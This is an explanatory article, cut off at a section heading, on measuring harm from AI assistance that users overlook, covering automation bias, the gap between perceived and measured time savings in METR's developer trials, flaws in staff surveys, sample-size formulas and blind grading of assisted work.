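# How to Detect Harm from AI Assistance That Its Users Do Not Notice

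## What users of AI assistance fail to notice, and why

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text, write code or suggest diagnoses. Most recent ones run on large language models, which learn to produce fluent text by training on huge amounts of it. People generally judge these tools by whether the work felt quick and the result looked right. That judgement can be wrong in ways that are hard for them to notice. Unnoticed degradation occurs when people reach a worse outcome with AI than they would have without it, and do not perceive it as worse.

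The definition of harm compares assisted work with what the same person would have produced alone, but users see only the assisted work. Someone who drafts a contract with an AI assistant cannot compare it with the one they would have drafted alone, because that one does not exist. Finding a mistake in the assisted draft does not show that the assistant made the work worse, since the unaided draft might have had more mistakes. An assisted draft with no visible mistakes may still be worse than the unaided one would have been.

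Researchers get around this by using other people or other tasks for the missing side of the comparison. In a randomised trial, they randomly choose who works with AI, or which tasks allow it, so that on average the two groups differ only in AI use. If people choose for themselves when to use AI, the people or tasks in the two groups may differ from the start, and the result mixes that difference with the effect of the tool. This distortion is called a selection effect.

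The distortion can be large enough to reverse a finding. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on small jobs such as adding numbers or writing a thank-you note. In one study, participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot, and those who did reported slightly more mental effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale). In another, participants were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or work alone, and the chatbot users reported clearly less effort (1.74 against 2.36). A likely reason is that people who could choose turned to the chatbot when a task felt hard.

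### Four kinds of harm

The harm may be an error in the finished work, such as a wrong figure, a missed diagnosis or a security hole. In a Stanford University experiment, participants left security holes more often when they programmed with an AI assistant. Users may also lose time. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them faster but took 19% longer with them. Some harms appear only later and fall on someone else, for instance when a program works today but is so tangled that next month's change takes twice as long. People may also lose skill, a worry that grew after doctors used to AI help in colonoscopy found fewer growths when they worked without it.

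| Kind of harm | What the user sees | When the harm shows | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the finished work | A complete, tidy result | When somebody relies on the flawed part, or never | Grading by judges who do not know whether AI helped; planting known mistakes to learn how many reviewers catch |
| Lost time | Less effort and a quick first draft | At once, but only on a clock | Timing comparable tasks with and without AI, and setting the result against users' own estimates |
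| Later costs | Accepted work and a closed task | Weeks or months on, often in another person's hands | Following the work after acceptance and counting repairs and rewrites |
| Lost skill | Good results while the tool is there | When the tool is missing or wrong | Testing people without the tool |

AI assistance can help on one of the four measures and do harm on another. An assistant may save a programmer an hour but introduce a bug, or improve every report an analyst writes this year while the analyst forgets how to write one without help. A benefit on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

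### Why the person doing the work misses it

The oldest explanation, automation bias, comes from research on autopilots and alarms. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, this bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medicine and military work traced the bias to limited attention, because people stop watching what the machine seems to be handling.

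Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how strong the tendency is with a chatbot. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and, on others, the intuitive wrong answer with a confident explanation. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had the chatbot available solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

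Confidence calibration is how closely people's confidence in their work matches how often it is right. A forecaster who says "80% sure" a hundred times and is right eighty times is well calibrated. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people working alone put their confidence at 65.3% on average, and those with the chatbot at 77.0%. If right and wrong advice came about equally often, the chatbot group solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, about five points more than people working alone, while their confidence was nearly twelve points higher. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident. A tool that is wrong on half of all questions is far worse than anything people would knowingly use at work, so the experiment measures how readily people accept wrong answers but not how often they encounter them in practice.

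Asking people to review the output more carefully does not reliably help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, reviewers who had to correct any AI error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because each flag meant extra work. People who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors.

The way language models write also makes their mistakes harder to notice. A colleague who is out of his depth tends to hesitate or leave gaps, and readers use these signs to decide what to check more carefully. A language model's prose is usually smooth whether or not its content is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answer to a question was to be correct, after showing them the answer and an explanation. Their estimates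 were too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to express doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low brought people's estimates closer to the truth.

Those models are several generations old and answered only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions correctly, so the size of the overestimate is probably different for current models. The response to length may well persist because it depends on readers. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar pattern across many studies, in which instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially when they are new to the subject.

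*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) offers some evidence of this in ordinary use. It analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In conversations that produced a document, a program or something similar, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) and to point out missing context (by 5.2 points). Perhaps users question output less when it looks finished. But Anthropic notes that people may test a program outside the conversation, and that accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks. The sample also probably leans towards early adopters, so the results could partly reflect which users were included and what kinds of task they brought.

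People may fail to notice lost time because they mistake saved effort for saved time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment with 1,237 people, in which one group predicted how long small tasks would take and another did them while a hidden timer ran. People expected AI to save more than a minute per task. Overall, it saved no significant time, but it lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Effort and duration were only weakly correlated (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Yu and colleagues suggest that tasks that feel easy also feel short, but they did not test this directly. Another explanation they offer is that people cannot picture working with AI as vividly as working alone, so they leave parts of the process out of their forecasts.

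The figures in *The efficiency-gain illusion* fit either account. On average, participants predicted that a task would take them 99 seconds without AI, close to the actual 93.7. With AI, they predicted 43.3 seconds but took 86.2, so they saved 7.5 seconds rather than the 55.7 they expected. On the easiest tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower. They spent more than half of their time with AI writing the prompt, a step people might overlook when predicting how long a task will take. However, every task took less than five minutes unaided, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Typing time matters less on longer tasks, and a newer model could do far more of the work.

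These errors would matter less if people soon found out they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether people found out. Participants answered hard questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They came to rely on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Participants who got no feedback did not learn to tell the two apart. The always-wrong chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%.

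Even immediate feedback only partly solves the problem. When Shaw and Nave told people after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and paid them for correct answers, the rejection rate for wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, so people still accepted more than half of it.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slower and harder to interpret. A mistake in a report may cause a problem months later, for someone else, and the problem may have several other possible causes. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that experience produces sound intuition only where the environment is predictable and people have a real opportunity to learn its patterns. Elsewhere it can produce confidence without skill. Kahneman had seen this as a young army psychologist in Israel, when he assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school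 showed that his unit's assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he remained just as convinced that he understood each candidate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, fear a severe form of the same problem in AI safety research, where the error may be discovered only after the system is in use.

### Why experience does not correct the error

Suppose a user makes a serious error in 5% of tasks without AI and 8% with it. The rate has gone up by more than half, but over 50 tasks the user should expect 4 serious errors instead of 2.5, which is too small a difference for the user to notice.

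Chance alone can change a user's error count by more than a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% would. If errors are independent, a user whose rate is still 5% will make four or more in about a quarter of all batches of 50 tasks. A user whose rate has risen to 8% will make two or fewer nearly as often. Even if that user did 50 tasks with AI and 50 without, and counted every error, the AI batch would have no more errors than the other about a third of the time. A test with a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference needs roughly a thousand tasks with AI and a thousand without.

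This calculation overstates what a user can notice, because it assumes that every error is discovered. If only half are, the user compares 2 known errors with assistance to 1.25 without it. Across an organisation, a thousand such users with 50 tasks each would make about 4,000 serious errors instead of 2,500, a clear increase in the total that none of them could see from their own work.

Training in statistics does not give people a feel for sample sizes. Kahneman and Klein recall a study in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists, including two textbook authors, how many cases a psychological experiment needs. The experts relied on intuition and got it wrong, although they knew the rules that would have given the right answer.

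Without a count, people judge the help by how it felt, which is a poor substitute. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles with an automatic helper that stepped in either on request or after a pause whose length the player had set. Performance was about the same in both cases, but players whose helper stepped in by itself had a higher opinion of it.

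Using AI may even lead people to overestimate how much time it saves. In Yu and colleagues' third study on small tasks, some people completed two tasks with AI and others completed two alone. Afterwards, those who had used AI were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. They also chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, although it again saved no time. The study covered a single session, so it cannot show the effects of months of use.

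AI use does not distort every kind of self-assessment. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their own scores on a final test. All groups underestimated their scores, and the predictions of those who had used AI were not statistically significantly less accurate than the predictions of those who had not. People may be better at predicting their own test scores than at judging how a tool affected their work.

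### Help that does help

AI often improves work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments and found productivity gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in workplaces. More than 70% of those experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so they are weaker evidence about complicated professional work. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from the same year in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the gain varied with the model, study design and type of case, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

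Because the results vary this much, one cannot safely assume that a particular tool helps or harms a particular team. Hospitals can gain on average while one of them does worse, and the clinicians there would have difficulty noticing.

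## Comparing how fast people feel with how fast they are

Lost time is the easiest of the four kinds of harm to measure, because it can be timed without relying on anyone's opinion of the tool. The perception gap is the difference between how much people believe AI changes their working time and the measured change. If people believe AI cuts their working time by 20% when it adds 10%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

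### How the comparison works

Participants list real tasks they plan to do and describe what each one involves. They forecast how long each task will take with AI and without it. A random draw then decides which tasks they may use AI for. They do the work, record how long it takes, and at the end estimate how much AI sped them up or slowed them down. The researchers compare both the forecasts and the final estimate with the difference in recorded time between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't.

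The draw has to come after the descriptions and forecasts. Someone who already knew that AI was available might describe a more ambitious job, and the extra work would look like slowness. The recorded time also has to include writing prompts, waiting for output, checking and repairing it, and making the changes that a reviewer asks for afterwards. Otherwise a tool that produces a draft in two minutes will appear to save a lot of time even if the draft then takes forty minutes to repair.

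Tasks vary widely in length, and random assignment may by chance put more of the long ones in one group. Researchers can adjust for this if people forecast how long each task would take without AI before the tasks are assigned. People's estimates at the end show whether using the tool corrected their expectations of it.

### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) is the full account of the METR trial that found a slowdown. The trial ran from February to June 2025 and tested tools that are now several generations old. Its result is therefore out of date, but its method is still the example to follow for this kind of measurement.

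The trial involved 16 developers who maintain or regularly contribute to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers submitted 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

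Becker and colleagues wanted a measure that AI could not inflate. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (changes a developer submits for review). An assistant can raise these counts by writing wordier code or making it easy to split one job into several. Timing a task that the developer has described in advance avoids most of this problem.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a job that takes an hour without AI, this is equivalent to expecting to need about 46 minutes with it, later believing it took 48, and actually taking 71. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and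 machine-learning specialists 38%.

The perception gap is better supported than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown goes as low as 2%, so the true slowdown may have been trivial. Even then, developers who believed they had saved 20% of their time would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they were wrong about how AI changed the time a task took. The recorded times came largely from the developers themselves, who reported how long they had spent on each task before and after review. METR had screen recordings to compare with these reports, and other ways of measuring the time gave a similar slowdown. The developers were not asked to add up the hours they logged, and they went on believing AI had sped them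 up even though those hours showed a slowdown.

The developers' forecasts also helped in analyzing the trial. A simple comparison of average times put the slowdown at 34%. Judging by the forecasts, the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%.

### What may have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One is the developers' mistaken belief that AI was saving them time. They were free to stop using it whenever it got in their way, but people who think a tool is making them faster have no reason to stop.

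The other four concern how well the tools suited the work. These developers knew their projects so well that the AI could offer little help, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. Maintainers had not written down much of what a contributor needs to know, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older programs depend on it. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. One reported wasting at least an hour on an attempt he then threw away.

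Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the AI, and read its output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often.

The evidence for several other explanations was mixed. Developers may have knowingly given up speed for comfort, since some said the work felt easier with AI and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. That would explain why they used it but not why they thought it was faster. They may also have done more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time when AI was available, but the difference was not statistically significant, and those who said they had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others. Lack of practice seems a weaker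 explanation, since developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. These comparisons split an already small sample, so Becker and colleagues present them as only suggestive.

Several participants told METR that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was sensible. One said that his tasks came "from the small end" of his normal work because METR had asked for jobs of two hours or less. After publication, another said he had held back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as big open-ended ones that were awkward to describe. A third found the slowdown believable and recalled that getting the AI to do repetitive work had been more fun than doing it by hand, though probably no faster. He expected larger gains from running several AI agents (programs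 that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision) at once, which the trial did not test.

These are good reasons not to apply the 19% to all programming, and Becker and colleagues warn against doing so. They think people starting new projects or working in unfamiliar code may well have gained from AI. The objections explain much less of the perception gap, because the developers' final estimates covered the study's own tasks, including any overuse of AI the study had caused.

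### Why the second experiment was harder to trust

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and younger than those in the first trial. METR again chose at random which tasks could involve AI.

This time, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR calls these results speedups and writes them as −18% and −4%. The figures are changes in task time, so the minus sign means faster work, not a slowdown.

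METR itself considers the data unreliable, mainly because of selection effects. By late 2025, more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so they gave up less money by refusing. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

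Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time unassisted. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by half on the other 40, for an overall saving of 23%. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 out of the experiment, the experiment covers only the remaining 70 tasks, where the average saving is about 11%. Randomizing which of the 70 are done with AI does not correct for the missing 30.

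Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly abandon long and tedious tasks, the remaining tasks done without AI are too short on average, and AI looks less useful than it was.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. This is plausible, but it rests partly on developers' own sense of which tasks would gain most from AI. In the first trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Withholding tasks lowers the estimate only to the extent that developers can identify the ones where AI really saves time. They can presumably tell when a task would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, but their predictions of smaller savings are much less reliable.

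Measuring time was also difficult when developers worked on more than one task at once. For example, a developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent, forty minutes on something else while it runs, and ten minutes checking the result. The task took an hour from start to finish but only twenty minutes of attention. Counting the full hour makes AI look slow, while counting only the twenty minutes leaves out any time lost on the other job because of the interruption. If the other job also involves an agent, the times become very hard to separate. Some of METR's developers said they could not report their hours properly for this reason. For people who work this way, how much they finish in a day or a week is a more meaningful measure, but an experiment on single tasks cannot provide it.

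Others reported that AI changed the kind of work they attempted or the quality of the result, such as how many tests they wrote. Comparing times alone does not measure either of these changes.

### The same gap on very small jobs

The two METR experiments involved skilled people and hard tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* shows a perception gap in quite different conditions. In its experiments on small jobs, the expected saving was 55.7 seconds and the actual saving was 7.5 seconds.

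Yu and colleagues had one sample of 600 people predict their own times and another of 1,001 do the tasks, because thinking about a task beforehand would have made people quicker at it. The comparison therefore depends partly on the two samples being similar. The researchers also removed wrong and careless answers so that rushed work would not count as fast work. This design shows the average person's error, but not how many individuals were wrong or by how much.

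To test whether people are optimistic about any kind of help, the researchers asked some participants to imagine help from a person described as highly intelligent. Participants expected this helper to cut the time from 94 seconds to about 83. They expected AI to cut it from 97 seconds to 41, so most of the optimism was specific to AI.

People also misjudged how often they would use AI. One group was asked how they would prefer to do each task, and they chose AI for 33% of the tasks. A separate group, who had access to the chatbot, used it for 47%. For five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, almost nobody in the first group chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it. If this carries over to workplaces, surveys that ask people how much they use AI may get inaccurate answers, in addition to any errors about what it does for them.

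In the companion experiment, Yu and colleagues found that AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder versions of the tasks and no time on the easy ones. Only three of the 24 tasks, including summarising a long article, became significantly faster. On a logic puzzle, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it because the chatbot's answer was long and hard to follow.

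People predicted their unassisted times well on average, so a team that cannot forbid AI for half of its work might record in advance how long it expects each task to take without AI, and use those forecasts as a rough baseline. This could be informative for short, familiar tasks, but it would be a weak substitute for randomly choosing which tasks may use AI when the work is like that of METR's developers, whose forecasts were only roughly accurate.

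### What staff surveys measure

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and companies rely on them to track how much AI speeds up their employees. The answers depend heavily on what people are asked to compare.

A researcher might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her main project, where AI makes no difference, and the other 10 using AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 120 hours, so she can truthfully report that she works three times as fast. But without AI she would never have spent 90 hours on charts and dashboards, and would have put those 10 hours into the main project. If the charts and dashboards are worth as much to her as 15 hours of project work, her week is worth 45 hours of project work instead of 40, a gain of about 13%.

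METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

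Survey respondents recalled a 30% gain in value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way and measured a slowdown. Their answers may be right, since the trial involved different people and work, and measured time rather than value. But we would also expect such answers from people who misremembered as the trial's developers did.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know the organisation's findings about overestimation better than anyone, and METR weakly believes this made their answers more realistic. It may equally have made them too cautious, or their work may offer fewer chances for AI to help.

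METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted the AI had. Another seemed to have agents doing a lot of useful work, though METR thought the gain was better described as one in speed or quantity than in value. Seven extreme cases are weak evidence about typical respondents, but this kind of check is easy to copy, because anyone who reports a tenfold increase in valuable work should be able to show some of it.

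The sample is another weakness. METR recruited through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university directories, social media and its staff's acquaintances, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who did may well be unusually keen on AI. Consistent answers to three differently worded questions could also all be wrong, because a person can bring the same mistaken belief to each. METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that has used both a survey and an experiment to measure the same thing in the same people.

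AI companies' internal surveys have similar problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 130 Anthropic employees answered one in March 2026 and that their median estimate was a fourfold increase in output from the model Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. It also counted developers producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

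In research on programming, self-reports tend to be higher than measurements. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found positive effects more often in people's perceptions than in objective measures. The studies are hard to combine because they used 187 different indicators of productivity between them, and a typical study used only about five. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, reports a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported or vendor-reported gains and the lowest independent measurements. It compares an Anthropic self-study, in which staff reported a 50% gain, with METR's first trial, and attributes the difference to the method of measurement alone because the models were of similar age. This conclusion is too strong, because Anthropic's staff and METR's open-source maintainers also did different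 work in different code, so some of the difference may be real.

A survey can still be useful if its designers account for these problems. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity in the company, who may have a better idea than individual employees of how the work would have gone without AI. It would also like to survey the same people again, to compare last year's forecasts with this year's answers. To test how much people value the tools, it suggests asking them to name a price for giving up the tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of those who do. In METR's own survey, where nobody had to pay, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep them.

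### Newer measurements

Recent evidence points to real gains from the latest models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task and eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

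This design avoids two of the problems that spoiled the late-2025 experiment. Participants cannot withhold tasks, because there is only one, and nobody has to work without AI. Counting active human time also removes some of the confusion over agents that run in the background. However, the pilot compares one model with another, so it shows how much the newer one adds but not how either compares with working unassisted. A program's running time is also an unusually clear target, so people can see at once whether the AI has helped.

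METR made a broader estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as described in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining records of model performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

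This figure measures how fast a company's models improve, not how fast its employees work, so it cannot confirm or refute the fourfold estimate from the staff survey. An engineer may produce four times as much while the project waits for computing time or a decision. Outsiders would also find the figure hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Still, it would be a mistake to cite the 19% slowdown of early 2025 as AI's current effect on programmers.

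### Choosing what to randomise

METR's first two experiments randomized by task. Experiments can also randomize by person or by team, and each choice allows a different kind of error.

| The draw decides for | What this makes easier | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | The same people work both ways, so differences in skill largely cancel out | People withhold tasks; lessons from one task carry over to the next; overlapping jobs confuse the timing |
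| Each person | Everyone keeps one way of working, and researchers can count what they finish in a week | Keen users refuse to join; differences in skill add noise |
| Each team | The count includes time that colleagues spend reviewing and repairing | There are few teams, so one unusual team can shift the result |

Randomly assigning AI access by person instead of by task removes much of the incentive to withhold particular tasks, since each participant has AI for either all of them or none. METR considered this for its next study but expected it to worsen the other selection effect. Developers who dislike doing half of their work without AI will be even less willing to join a study that may require them to do all of it that way.

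Randomly assigning whole teams instead of individuals is worth the extra effort when one person's use of AI takes up other people's time. If a programmer with AI submits twice as many changes, her colleagues have to review them. If those colleagues are in the group without AI, the reviewing slows their work and makes AI look better than it is. When the whole team is in the same group, the extra review time is counted as part of AI's effect. Researchers can also have each person or team switch between working with and without AI every week or two. This helps with skill differences and overlapping jobs, but habits from one period may carry over into the next.

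Researchers must also decide who picks the tasks. Fixed tasks make results comparable and prevent participants from biasing the selection, but the researcher's choice of task can determine the result. Becker and colleagues give the example of an early experiment in which programmers with AI were 56% faster at building a simple web server. The exercise resembled much of the text that language models learn from, and participants could see the automatic tests their program had to pass. Self-chosen tasks are closer to real work, and they suit an experiment as long as participants are willing to submit a fair sample of what they do. METR's developers were no longer willing to do so by late 2025.

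The measured effect of AI depends on the people as much as on the tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises an older randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised output by 26% on average. Most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior ones who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The trial measured output by counting pull requests, and AI can inflate that count. Even so, the pattern fits METR's first trial, where every participant was an expert in the code they worked on. An average from a mixed workforce could hide a slowdown among its most experienced members.

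When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can still use records of work to estimate an upper bound on how much time an AI tool could have saved. METR did this with 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

A trial with a few dozen tasks can detect only very large effects. The first METR trial had 246 tasks, and its confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. By a rough calculation from that interval's width, a similar trial of the same size would have an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown only if AI made tasks take about 25% longer. It would need around 1,300 tasks to have the same chance of detecting a 10% slowdown.

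Errors require even more, because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Suppose a serious error turns up in a share p₁ of unassisted tasks and p₂ of assisted ones. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI makes no difference. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

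For a rise from 5% to 8%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, and the squared difference is 0.0009. That gives about 1,060 tasks in each group, or more than 2,100 altogether. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the same formula gives about 140 per group. A medium-sized department could therefore run a trial large enough to detect a tripling of serious errors, but not a rise of three percentage points, which could be just as important where errors are expensive. A trial with as many tasks as METR's first one would miss the smaller rise about five times in six.

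These numbers assume that the tasks are independent, which is roughly true when each task is randomly assigned to a group. If each person is assigned instead, all of a careless participant's errors fall in one group. The required number of tasks is then multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ measures how similar the results of one person's tasks are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different people) to 1 (identical). With 20 tasks per person and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and detecting the rise from 5% to 8% takes about 3,070 tasks per group, or 154 people. If whole teams of eight are assigned, it takes about 60 teams per group, even with a ρ of only 0.05 across all of a team's tasks.

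Few organisations have 120 comparable teams. A company that finds no significant increase in errors in a smaller trial learns very little unless it also reports the range of increases its data cannot rule out. The trial needs even more tasks if reviewers miss errors. If they find only half of the errors in each group, they will measure error rates of 2.5% and 4%, and the trial will need about 2,190 tasks per group instead of 1,060.

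## Grading the work without knowing who had AI help

Researchers can measure lost time with a clock, but someone has to judge the quality of the finished work. Graders who expect AI-assisted work to be sloppy may look harder for mistakes in it, and those who like the tool may look less hard. Blind grading avoids this bias by not telling graders whether AI helped with the work. It is the main way to find flaws that the people who did the work overlooked.

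### How to grade blind

Before reading any submissions, researchers write down what counts as a flaw, how serious each kind is, and how to count work that is blank or does not run. If they waited until afterwards, they could easily draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable work where it happens to favour one group.

Someone who will not be grading then removes names, dates and traces of the tool, such as a leftover prompt. That person gives each piece a random code, shuffles the two groups together and keeps the key from the graders until all the grades are in.

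At least two graders judge each piece separately. Researchers usually report how well they agree as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pieces on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two graders each call a random 90% of programs insecure, they agree 82% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time instead, their kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A high kappa means the graders apply the criteria consistently, but they could still be biased, since two people who both distrust AI can agree perfectly.

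Hidden tests help where a computer can check the answer. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. The students could check their work with 11 automatic tests. The researchers graded it with 43 more that the students never saw, which used unusual inputs such as missing values. One student's function passed the visible tests but allowed a long item name to overwrite neighbouring memory, one of the most dangerous flaws a C program can have. The researchers also tested each function alongside correct versions of the others, so that one bad function could not make the whole program fail.

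Most professional work has no such tests, so a panel of experts has to grade it. The panel should score the answer's correctness separately from its presentation.

Finally, before they get any feedback, participants state how likely each of their answers is to be right. Researchers have to ask both groups, because people are often overconfident without AI too.

Automatic scanners for security flaws grade code without regard to who had help. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, prefer them to human experts and language models because they give the same result every time. But three teams that compared assisted and unassisted programmers tried scanners and went back to reading the code themselves. Sandoval and colleagues found that scanners raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered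 Security Evaluation of Copilot*, report that their scanner found none of the flaws in their test samples. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had much the same experience with a different scanner.

### When the style gives the AI away

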